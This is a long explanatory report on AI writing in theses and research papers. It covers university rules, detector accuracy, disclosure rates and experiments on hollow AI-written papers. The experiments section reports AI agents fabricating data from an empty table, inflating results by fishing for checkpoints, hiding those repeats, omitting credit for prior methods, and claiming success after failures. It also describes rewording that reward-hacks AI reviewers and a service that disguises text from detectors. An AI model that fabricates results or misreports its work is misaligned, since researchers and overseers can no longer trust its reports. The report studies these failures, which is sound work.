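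Some Chinese rules do not use percentages. Xi'an Jiaotong University requires the supervisor's consent to any AI use in a thesis and forbids candidates from copying AI text into it. In May 2026 the Chinese Society of Academic Degrees and Graduate Education issued a national guide that makes the candidate primarily responsible for AI use. According to a newsletter from China University of Mining and Technology, the guide also calls for a statement of tools, versions, purposes and settings, and for questioning at the defence. The guide is closer to the rules at DCU and Oxford than to those at Lanzhou.

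Indian universities have set similar limits. Visvesvaraya Technological University, in the state of Karnataka, capped AI-generated content in theses at 20% in January 2026, after finding theses that were up to 70% AI-generated, according to Deccan Herald's *Visvesvaraya Technological University to allow up to 20% AI-generated content in research* (2026). The university returns a thesis that exceeds the cap and rejects it after repeated failures. Millennium Post's *New Regulations* reported that Calcutta University was planning a 10% cap, subject to approval by its governing Syndicate. Deccan Chronicle's *OU Warns PhD Students Using AI Tools For Theses, Cites Plagiarism Risk* (2026) reported that Osmania University in Hyderabad scans theses with software and tells scholars to rewrite the sections it flags.

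India's national regulator, the University Grants Commission, does not seem to have set a percentage limit on AI-generated text. NDTV's *UGC introduces tougher curbs on AI misuse and plagiarism in PhD research* lists penalties that rise at 10%, 40% and 60%, but these are shares of copied text. The plagiarism software that the government supplies to universities can also report AI-generated content, according to a 2024 government answer to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha. This overlap may explain how limits on copied text led to limits on AI-generated text.

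Percentages were already a poor test of plagiarism. After Lucknow University flagged 116 of 121 theses, Plagiarism Today's *University Flags 95% of Theses for Plagiarism* (2026) objected that plagiarism depends on attribution, so a thesis with no copied text can contain it and one with a lot of properly cited text may not. AI scores are harder to check than plagiarism scores, because an examiner can compare a passage flagged for plagiarism with its source, but an AI-generated passage has no original. AI detectors also miss some AI text and flag some human writing. Even a perfect detector would only show who chose the words, which is weak evidence of who did the research and hardly any evidence of whether the candidate understands it.

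### One thesis under three sets of rules

Suppose Ruiz's thesis has 50,000 words and she used AI in four ways. She searched for papers with it and read the ones she cited. She had it write a short script to fit curves to her data, and tested the script. She wrote a 10,000-word results chapter and had a chatbot rewrite its sentences in more fluent English. She also had the chatbot draft a 7,000-word literature review, which she edited lightly.

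| What the AI did | Auckland | Royal Holloway | Lanzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for papers | Needs the supervisors' approval | Allowed, though databases are preferable | Not measured |
| Wrote a short script | Needs approval; she records how she checked it | Allowed if she reviews, tests and acknowledges it | Not measured; forbidden if it counts as generating her analysis |
| Recast the results chapter | Needs approval; she identifies the modified text | Forbidden | Counts towards the 15% if the detector flags it |
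| Drafted the literature review | Needs approval; she identifies the text | Forbidden | Counts towards the 15% if the detector flags it |

At Auckland, the outcome depends almost entirely on Hale. The guidelines require the thesis to be Ruiz's own original intellectual contribution, but they don't explicitly rule out an AI-drafted review. A strict supervisor would refuse permission, and a relaxed one might grant it by email. At Royal Holloway, Hale can only advise, and the recast chapter and the drafted review are both breaches.

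The Lanzhou limit allows Ruiz 7,500 words. If the detector flagged the whole literature review and nothing else, she would score 14% and pass. If it flagged only the recast chapter, she would score 20% and fail, although she did that research and wrote the first version herself. If it flagged both, she would score 34%. She could then meet the limit by restoring her original, clumsier results chapter and leaving the literature review as the chatbot wrote it. The resulting thesis might well comply with the notice's separate ban on generating core content too, because that ban does not mention literature reviews.

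### Who checks a declaration

Only the candidate signs Auckland's form. Supervisors must approve AI use in advance, but they do not certify at the end that the candidate kept to what they approved. Westminster comes a little closer to certification by supervisors, because the candidate must declare that the supervisory team approved the use. Westminster also tells candidates to record the agreement in their supervision notes, so an examiner with doubts could ask the university to compare the declaration with the notes. Royal Holloway's supervisors do not "endorse, certify, or assume responsibility for" AI-assisted content, though they must contact the Doctoral School if they suspect unauthorised use.

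The Indian regulator takes the opposite approach to plagiarism. According to NDTV, supervisors may lose the right to take on new candidates, or to supervise at all, if the plagiarism is substantial or repeated. That gives them a strong reason to read drafts closely, but also a reason to keep quiet about a problem they notice late.

A supervisor's signature may not be good evidence that the supervisor has checked a thesis. Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics checked how 1,053 candidates in its 2026 cohort had responded to criticism at a rehearsal for the defence. Its *关于2026届研究生学位论文专项检查结果的通报* found that most supervisors had signed the review page without writing any comments, and that some with several students had pasted the same comments for all of them. The check covered ordinary revisions, not AI, but the same supervisors have to agree to a revised thesis before the graduate school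 retests it for AI text. Supervisors who sign dozens of routine forms are unlikely to treat one about AI differently.

Examiners see the declaration because it is in the thesis. Auckland, DCU and others forbid examiners to upload the thesis to an AI system or run it through a detector. At Auckland, an examiner with concerns raises them in the written report, and the university investigates.

DCU has a more careful procedure, in which an examiner with a concern tells only the chair before the viva, not the other examiner, the supervisor or the student. The chair can record the concern and advise the examiner to raise it during normal questioning. If doubts remain, the examiners can note them and the student's answers on the examination form, and these may affect the result. Evidence of a serious breach goes to the university's misconduct process. The secrecy keeps one examiner's hunch from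 prejudicing the other and prevents the student from rehearsing answers. But two examiners who each had a faint doubt about the same chapter would not learn before the viva that they shared it.

Examiners may also want to see more than the declaration. Birmingham advises candidates to keep records of their exchanges with AI, since these can protect them if someone questions whether the work is theirs. Under Auckland's guidelines, candidates should keep drafts, prompts and raw outputs of any substantive use that the thesis doesn't describe in full. But for writing help, the declaration they sign commits them to producing detailed records only if their supervisor asked them to keep such records, so what Ruiz's examiners could see might depend on whether Hale had asked years earlier.

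## Measurements of AI writing and of how often it is disclosed

A percentage limit on AI text in a thesis depends on software being able to measure that text, and a disclosure rule is informative only if enough authors comply. Researchers have tested both assumptions. They measure AI writing either by running individual documents through an AI-text detector or by tracking changes in word use across a body of literature. The word-use method estimates the total amount of AI writing but can't show whether a particular author used AI.

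### How a detector scores one document

Most detectors are trained on texts labelled as human or AI-written. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built several this way. They took 4,000 abstracts that *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT, and had 23 AI models rewrite each one. They then trained a small language model to tell the originals from the rewrites. Such a detector gives each new text a score and flags the text if the score is above a threshold its developer chooses. Nakajima and Mizuno set theirs to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

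The main score for a long document is often the share of its text that a detector flags. Pangram, a commercial detector used in several of the studies discussed here, divides a text into windows and labels each one. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) scores a book by the percentage of its windows that Pangram labels as anything other than human-written. On this measure, if Pangram divided Ruiz's thesis on coated steel into 200 windows and flagged 28, the thesis would score 14%.

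That score does not mean that AI wrote 14% of the thesis. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) stresses that such percentages are detector outputs and that nobody has independently established the true share. It also notes that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 places AI translations and reference sections outside the detector's scope and warns of errors when software extracts text from a PDF. A thesis is usually a PDF with a long reference list, and at Royal Holloway it may legitimately contain AI translation.

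### How detectors err

The best detectors now rarely flag old human writing. Pangram labelled only one of 5,000 original PNAS abstracts as AI-generated. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Free detectors are much weaker, and four that Nakajima and Mizuno tested missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites.

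Pangram's miss rate depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. Pangram labeled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human-written, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download. It also missed a larger share in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%).

Nakajima and Mizuno's results with their own detectors suggest that detectors learn the vocabulary of the models in their training data, so they fail when a new model favours different words. A detector trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites, and one trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Most new releases did not cause such a large drop. Detectors trained on three models from the GPT-5.6 series also caught almost none of the rewrites by GPT-4, an older model. This matters for theses because a candidate who started in 2023 may have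 used several generations of chatbot by submission.

To cover every model at once, Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors on each abstract and flagged it if any one of them detected AI writing. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human-written abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

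Detectors also have trouble distinguishing AI-assisted editing from AI drafting. Karr and colleagues tested this with 642 published abstracts from four fields and Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. In one condition, the model was given only the abstract and told to improve its prose. In another, it wrote a new abstract from the article. Pangram flagged 97% of the new abstracts, but also 64% of the improved ones from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% of the improved abstracts from those periods, respectively. The instructions asked for rewriting that sounded more human, which goes beyond a grammar check, but many authors would call the result polishing.

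Karr and colleagues then passed all the texts through Undetectable AI, a service that rewords text to evade detection. Fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites were still flagged by either detector. At the time of the test, an author who openly used a chatbot for polishing was more likely to be flagged than one who had it write everything and then disguised the result. Pangram released a version in May 2026 that does better on disguised text, so the gap may have narrowed. Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector score should at most prompt a review of the drafts, the revision history and the author's own explanation.

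### Flagged authors among 1,000 theses

Conferences as well as universities act on such scores. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, analysed every submission to its 2026 position paper track with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. The number of authors wrongly accused in such a screen depends on its error rate and on how many authors used AI.

Suppose a university screens 1,000 theses with a detector that catches 90% of those containing AI drafting. The table's figures for the theses are invented, and its error rates are based on the tests above, which covered abstracts. Each cell gives the number of flagged authors who used no AI, out of all flagged authors.

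| Share of human-written theses wrongly flagged | If 20 theses contain AI drafting | If 300 do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | fewer than 1 of 18 | fewer than 1 of 270 |
| 1% | 10 of 28 (35%) | 7 of 277 (3%) |
| 12% | 118 of 136 (87%) | 84 of 354 (24%) |

At an error rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags about the same number of people in both columns, but they make up a third of everyone flagged when few candidates use AI. A flag is therefore weaker evidence in a department where AI drafting is rare, even with the same software.

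The table leaves out candidates who used AI only for editing that their university allows. Suppose 300 candidates had AI draft text, 200 had it polish their prose with permission, and 500 used none. If the detector flags 64% of the polished theses, as Pangram did with the older abstracts, it will flag 128 candidates who followed the rules, along with 270 who had AI draft text and 5 who used none. A third of the 403 flagged candidates would have done nothing wrong. Cutting the false-flag rate for theses written without AI to 0.02% would spare only the five who used none, so it would hardly help a university that permits polishing.

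### Estimating the total from word use

Researchers can estimate total AI use without identifying who used it, by looking for words that have suddenly become more common. In PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature, "delve" appeared 349 times in 2020 and 2,847 times in 2023, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* (2024). One version of the method projects each word's frequency from the years before ChatGPT and counts the uses above that projection, which gives a minimum estimate of AI use.

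A fuller version treats the literature as a mixture. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, used it on the adjectives in millions of abstracts. If α is the share of AI text, then for each word

> observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text.

Software estimates α, the share of abstracts written by AI, by finding the value that best fits the frequencies of all the words together. In an invented example with one word, suppose the word appears in 1% of human-written abstracts and 21% of AI-written ones, and researchers find it in 50 of 1,000 new abstracts, or 5%. Then α is (5 − 1) ÷ (21 − 1), or 20%, so AI wrote about 200 of the abstracts. Subtracting the human rate of 1% accounts for people who use the word naturally.

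Accusing all 50 authors who used the word would be unfair, because eight of them wrote their own abstracts. It would also miss another 158 AI-written abstracts that don't contain the word. Combining many words would give stronger evidence about each author, but the method would then be an AI detector and make the same kinds of mistakes.

Word counts are safer for estimating totals because researchers can check them on papers from before chatbots, when the true figure was zero, and because one unusual writer barely changes the average. However, people may pick up words common in chatbot text from reading it, and those words differ between older and newer models. He and Bu also accept that the method can mistake formulaic technical prose for AI text and cannot distinguish language polishing from drafting. Researchers can also estimate totals with detectors if they first measure how often the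 detectors flag texts from before ChatGPT.

### Dissertations

*How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026), the largest study of doctoral theses, used a detector in this way. It collected the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) doctorates in the United States between 2019 and May 2026. The sample includes nearly everyone in the life, physical and mathematical sciences, and about 85% of engineers. The researchers ran every abstract through Pangram. They also tested a random sample of full dissertations, which confirmed that AI writing in the abstract is a reasonable guide to AI writing in the rest. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the study as a working paper on 5 October 2026.

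Gross and colleagues found no AI writing before 2023. According to China Science Daily, relaying a report in *Nature*, they found it in 1.7% of abstracts in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. Mathematics and computer science had the highest share, at 36%. Pangram classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated, though Karr's experiment suggests that this label describes the wording. A student who wrote a careful abstract and had a chatbot rewrite it could easily receive that label.

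False flags don't seem to have inflated these figures. Pangram flagged almost nothing from the four years before 2023, when many doctoral students also wrote in a second language, and the same version, 3.3.2, produced a single false flag in 5,000 when Nakajima and Mizuno tested it. The true share may well be higher, because that version missed about a third of the AI rewrites across the 23 models they tried. If it also missed a third of the students' AI abstracts, the 2026 share would be about 44%, but this is only a rough guide because students don't use those models in equal numbers.

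AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries and in lower-ranked programmes. The first pattern would be expected if many students use AI to improve or translate their English. The difference by programme rank is harder to interpret. Students in lower-ranked programmes may get less help with writing from their supervisors, but the study did not measure supervision.

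Gross and colleagues also used LinkedIn to trace graduates' jobs, comparing people from the same programme and year. Among those who had taken their first degree in the United States, graduates with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry. The link was weaker among those who had taken their first degree elsewhere. Gross fears that having AI construct scientific arguments deprives students of practice in forming ideas and thinking critically, much as Fourie's model would predict.

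The job data cannot show this. Gross himself offers the explanation that a student who has already decided to join a company has less reason to spend weeks perfecting a dissertation that few employers will read. Pay and the scarcity of academic posts also affect the choice. Since AI writing only appeared in 2023, these graduates started their jobs recently, and it's too early to know whether they do worse research.

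Philosophers seem to use AI less in their dissertations. The same team analysed philosophy abstracts at the request of Justin Weinberg, editor of the philosophy news site Daily Nous. In *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, Weinberg (2026) reports AI writing in 1.3% of them in 2024, 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% so far in 2026, with about a quarter of the year's expected dissertations analysed. An abstract counted if Pangram attributed more than 2% of its text to AI. That is six words in a 300-word abstract, so the threshold excludes almost nothing that Pangram flags, and the figures are a poor guide to how much AI text each abstract contains.

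The sample is also incomplete. Searching the database for "philosophy" in any field returned far too many dissertations, while searching only the department field found just one from Stanford's philosophy department in a decade. The team used a newer version of Pangram for philosophy than for the sciences, so Weinberg's comparison, which puts philosophy's rate at about a third of the STEM rate, is approximate. The philosophy figures could be wrong by a fair margin without changing the upward trend.

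Other evidence on dissertations is more limited. *Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025* (Ison, 2025) also reports a rise. In May 2026 Pangram's makers announced that more than half of a sample of 100 Doctor of Education dissertations contained some AI text, according to Backlist's *AI-generated text in Doctor of Education dissertations* (2026). "Some" could mean one flagged window in a 200-page document, so the result is compatible with very heavy use of AI or with many candidates having a few paragraphs polished. The sample is also small, and the company sells the detector.

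### Research papers

Estimates of AI use in papers have risen quickly. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier studies that found AI-modified text in up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024, and in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published that year. NeuronFeed describes a newer study of 12,750 arXiv papers in ten fields, covering 2021 to July 2026, which used a detector built for academic writing. The detector now classifies over 30% of papers as AI-written, down from a peak near 39% early in 2026. It flagged 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT, which gives a rough estimate of its false positive rate.

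Computer science came first at 65%, followed by quantitative biology at 56% and electrical engineering at 51%. Mathematics was at 0.7%, which seems implausibly low, probably because the detector struggles with text full of equations. Karr's tests show a different pattern. Among original abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. It flagged no theology abstracts from 2013–15, so much of the difference could be due to real AI use rather than theologians' writing style. But with fewer than 100 abstracts per field, neither ranking of fields is very reliable.

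Scientists who use AI also appear to write more papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The study dated each author's adoption of AI from the first paper whose abstract showed statistical signs of it, and compared the author's later output with that of similar scientists whose abstracts showed none. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (a biology server) and 60% on SSRN, which is mainly for social science. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest gains, 43% to 89% depending on the server.

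These percentages may overstate the effect. A scientist who writes ten papers has ten chances to produce one that looks AI-assisted, so the method may be more likely to detect adoption during productive periods. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption dates may depend on output and do not claim to have shown causation. But the preprints were written before AI systems could reason at length or search the literature in depth, so current systems may have larger effects.

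Their most important finding for accountability is about whether prose is evidence of a paper's quality. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether a journal or conference had published each preprint by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference.

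Ruiz's examiners could once learn something from how well a chapter was written. This finding is the best large-scale evidence that readers of papers can now learn much less that way. Kusumegi and colleagues go further and conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak science. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also fit if reviewers recognised the style and marked the papers down for it, or if authors with weaker projects relied more on AI.

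After adopting AI, authors were 12% more likely to cite books, and their references were slightly more recent and no more skewed towards famous papers. This is evidence against the fear that chatbots steer everyone to the same well-known work, though authors may not have read everything they cited.

### The disclosure gap

He and Bu checked whether declarations of AI use rose along with AI writing, as they would if authors followed the rules. They studied 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. By January 2025 about 70% of the journals had a policy on AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing and 2 allowed it without disclosure. AI writing grew at the same pace in journals with and without a policy.

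He and Bu take this as a sign that the policies have failed to restrain AI use. But nearly all of the policies permit AI and ask authors to report it, so they were never likely to reduce its use, and the better test is whether authors report it. Among 75,172 full texts published from 2023 onwards, He and Bu found 76 (0.1%) that disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it.

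Journals with AI policies published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use. Such journals made up about 70% of the total, so this is roughly the share one would expect if having a policy made no difference.

The 40-to-1 figure probably exaggerates the number of rule-breakers. It is a statistical estimate for the whole group divided by a count of declarations, and the estimate includes light polishing that some journals exempt. The count covers statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, and may have missed disclosures made in separate declarations of the kind Elsevier requires. Many policies were also new, and papers published in early 2025 had often been submitted long before.

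The gap is smaller in publishers' own data. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) ran submissions to its journals through Pangram, as *Nature* reported and Price (2025) noted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. Of 7,177 manuscripts submitted in the first half of 2025, Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36%, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of submissions. Even if every manuscript with a disclosure was flagged, three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts had no disclosure.

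| Texts | Show AI writing | Disclose AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals, early 2025 | about 17%, implied by the 40-to-1 ratio | 0.43% |
| Submissions to AACR journals, first half of 2025 | 36% | 9% |
| US STEM dissertations, January to May 2026 | 29% | under 5% |

The dissertation figures need a different explanation from the journal ones. Gross and colleagues collected the policies of 146 research-intensive American universities and found few that explicitly address dissertations. Many students may not have disclosed AI use because nobody had asked them to. Auckland and Dublin City University require a statement from every candidate, so failing to disclose would break the rules there.

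Nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the extent of their AI use, according to a 2026 Oxford University Press survey of authors reported in Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). People tend to under-report embarrassing behaviour in surveys, so the true figure could be higher. He and Bu suggest that authors are unsure how much use they have to report, and worry that editors and readers will think less of their work. Disclosure will probably stay incomplete as long as authors are more likely to suffer for admitting to AI use than for hiding it.

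### Wording and the research behind it

None of these figures measures how much work has no real research behind it. Suppose Ruiz runs her experiment properly and has a chatbot write the abstract, while a colleague invents all the data but writes the paper without AI. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag only Ruiz's paper.

Two of the studies contain AI-assisted prose, which both teams disclosed. Gross and colleagues used Claude to draft parts of their discussion and data appendix, then substantially revised the text. He and Bu used Gemini and GPT-5 to polish some of their language. Both papers rest on large datasets and methods that other researchers can criticise.

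Kusumegi and colleagues came closest to measuring research quality, using publication as a stand-in. But publication depends on reviewers, so a hollow paper that fools them counts as a good one. A journal's decision also doesn't show whether the author could explain the work. To find out whether AI-drafted papers are hollow more often than others, researchers would have to check the data, code and references in a sample of each, without knowing which papers AI had drafted.

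## Experiments on whether reviewers detect hollow papers

Researchers who set an AI system a task can check the paper it writes against the data, code and logs to find out whether the paper is hollow. A peer reviewer usually has only the manuscript. Since 2025, several groups have made such checks, some to measure how often AI research agents write hollow papers and others to test whether reviewers notice. Most of the reviewers in these experiments were AI systems, so there is much less evidence about human reviewers.

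### How often agents write hollow papers

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, an agent it said could automate the whole research process. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave it working code for a small recommender system, the kind of software that suggests films, and asked for ways to make such systems use less energy. They supplied two ideas and the AI Scientist added ten. Coding errors stopped five of the twelve experiments. The other seven became manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment the agent was supposed to compare four settings of a method, but it tested only one and never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method then looked more accurate than the standard one, although by design it could only save energy.

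Each manuscript required about $6 in AI fees and 3.5 hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compared the results to a student's rushed assignment and thought the student might pass if the instructor did not look at the code. The AI Scientist ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so these failure rates are a poor guide to current agents.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested newer models on 33 tasks that nobody could honestly complete. Each contained a hidden obstacle, such as a data file with column headings but no rows, and the right response was to stop and report the problem. Seven models attempted every task, for a total of 231 runs. Annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%), and either misconduct or flawed work in 34.2%.

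In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received an empty table of sensor readings from industrial machines. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibrations and temperatures, and wrote a maintenance schedule. This is like Ruiz, the doctoral candidate with the coated steel plates, handing over a spreadsheet with no weights and receiving a report that the coating worked.

The standard instructions in this test forbade the agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. When Yang and colleagues removed those instructions from the three tasks with missing data, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% of runs to 3.2%. The agents still made up data in 56% of runs, compared with 57% before, but they nearly always admitted it. A researcher who orders an agent to deliver a finished report whatever happens presumably bears some of the blame if the agent makes up data.

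Every task was a trap, so the 34.2% does not estimate how many AI-written papers are hollow. The researchers labelled the runs themselves, did not measure how well the annotators agreed, and had no comparison group of people working under the same pressure.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a hard but possible task that Epoch AI, a research group, gave to two agents, one running on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper it had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both write-ups inflated the results. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its log that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints",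 but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its repeats at all.

The write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing methods the agents had built on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that already knew of the human paper, scored higher by partly rebuilding that paper's method without crediting it. A person who did that could face an allegation of plagiarism. Owen and Bye note that the descriptions of the methods were not directly untrue, but left out that the methods did little, already existed, or both. A reviewer could therefore check every sentence of such a description without finding a false one.

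Some hollow results are much easier to spot. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to have a chain of six agents produce a machine learning paper. Three of the attempts failed before the end. According to a forum post with the same title, the agents reported success after obvious failures and described an error of exactly zero as a successful validation of the hypothesis. An experienced reviewer would suspect a bug on seeing an error of zero, but would have no reason to suspect an invented set of machine temperatures with a believable average.

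### What AI reviewers accept

The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts in the test by Beel and colleagues. This is weak evidence that it can detect hollow papers, because it missed the most serious faults, including the flawed results. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although conference reviewers had accepted five of the ten.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had an agent write papers on AI topics without running any experiments, so every result was invented. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored the papers. The researchers set the pass mark so that the models would accept about 32% of real submissions, matching the ICLR conference's acceptance rate in 2025. The models accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the agent had presented them.

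The widely cited figure of 82% comes from the lower of two pass marks, 6.67 rather than 7 out of 10, at which acceptance ranged from 49% to 82%. One extra point from one of the three reviewers is enough to close the gap between the marks. Because the acceptance rates depend so much on a single point, they are best read as rough.

The reviewers sometimes noticed a problem and passed the paper anyway. Depending on the presentation, o3 raised integrity concerns about 26% to 51% of the fabricated papers, and the other two models did so for fewer than 9%. But o3 still gave a passing score to between a quarter and a half of the papers it had doubted. An editor who sorted papers by average score without reading the reports would miss these doubts. Asking the models to check for fabrication while reviewing did not solve this. At least one of them raised a concern about 86% of papers, up from 57%,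 but they also accepted 44%, up from 28%.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues asked the models only whether a paper contained fabricated or unsupported material, using 50 real ICLR submissions and 50 fabricated papers. The last column of the table applies their results to a hypothetical conference with 1,000 submissions, 50 of them fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Share of flagged papers at the conference that are fabricated |
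|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 64% | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 12% | 10% |

If papers were picked at random, 5% of them would be fabricated, so o4-mini would do slightly worse than chance. Some of the real submissions may have deserved a flag. If so, the models were better than they looked, but probably still not useful.

Rewording a paper can also change the scores AI reviewers give it, even when the research stays the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two AI systems rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions in a dozen ways, instructing them to keep the methods, results and findings. Five AI reviewers then scored the versions. The framing of evidence and novelty affected scores most. The largest average changes were a gain of 0.93 and a loss of 0.73 on a ten-point scale, though the averages across all rewrites and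 reviewers were only about 0.16 up and 0.14 down. Reviewers told to demand concrete evidence and not to reward presentation gave scores 1.36 points lower on average, but wording still affected their scores.

This is a problem for honest authors, and dishonest ones can exploit it. Confining claims to the settings tested lowered scores by about 0.3, so if Ruiz writes only that the coating worked on sixty plates in salt water, an AI reviewer may score her lower than a bolder author with the same data. However, the rewriting systems could also change tables and captions, and automatic checks covered only items such as citations, code and equations. Some of the change in scores may therefore come from changes in content that Li and colleagues did not intend.

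Newer AI reviewers look better in tests of their criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A reviewing agent based on GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, against 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. AI reviewers also raised problems that no human had raised. But their criticisms overlapped with one another far more than those of human reviewers did, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person.

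AAAI, another large AI conference, tried out AI reviews on its 2026 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes the system, which could run code and search the web. It caught more of the errors that researchers had planted in published papers than a plain language model did. Conference participants preferred its reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

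Neither result contradicts BadScientist. The *Nature* papers had all passed review at leading journals, and the scientists rated the criticisms, not the reviewers' ability to catch invented data. Planted errors usually leave a contradiction in the text that a careful reader can find, but a fabricated dataset may not.

### What human reviewers notice

Reviewers missed faults long before AI drafting. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals. The paper had flaws that a competent reviewer should have seen, but 157 journals accepted it and 98 rejected it. Reviewers commented on the scientific problems in only 36 of the submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway, much as o3 passed papers it had flagged as doubtful. Many of the journals seem to have done little or no reviewing, so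 the acceptance rate is a poor guide to how well reputable journals review papers.

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported a fairer test in *JAMA*. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, and sent it to the journal's own reviewers, who worked from the manuscript alone. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and 16% commented on none.

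Since ChatGPT's release, experiments with human experts have mostly tested whether they recognise AI writing. In a 2023 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write abstracts with invented results from the titles of published medical papers. Reviewers who knew that some abstracts were fake recognised 68% of the fakes and mistook 14% of the real ones for generated. The physicists who judged anonymous research proposals in 2026 caught more of the AI-written ones but also mistook more of the human ones for AI-written. Neither experiment required reviewers to judge whether the research was sound.

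Blind comparisons of whole papers have a similar limit. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) describes an evaluation in which ten experts rated the perceived quality of five AI-written and fifteen human-written papers on detecting diabetic eye disease, using a scale from one to five. The original fonts and layouts were removed from the human papers. This is a good way to keep the source from influencing the marks, but a hollow paper can still earn a high mark for perceived quality.

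The largest set of human reviews of agent-written papers comes from the company Analemma. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, which produced 166 AI research papers without human help during a public deployment. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of them, using a form with scores and integrity checks. They judged some papers strong, and also found narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems. Tang and colleagues kept the weak papers as well as the good ones, so their results are more informative than a company's selected successes.

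The reviewers presumably knew that an AI system had written the papers, and two of the system's developers were among them. Without an independent check of every paper against its code, we also cannot calculate how many hollow papers the reviewers missed. The system did, however, write papers faster than the reviewers assessed them. According to Yang and colleagues, it finished its first 100 papers in 228 hours. The reviews took three weeks, and 26 papers received none.

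Researchers would learn more by sending human reviewers a mixture of sound and hollow manuscripts on similar topics, without telling them which were hollow or which ones AI had drafted, and giving half of the reviewers the data and code. No one seems to have published such an experiment on whole AI-drafted papers yet.

### When the reviewers already know the question

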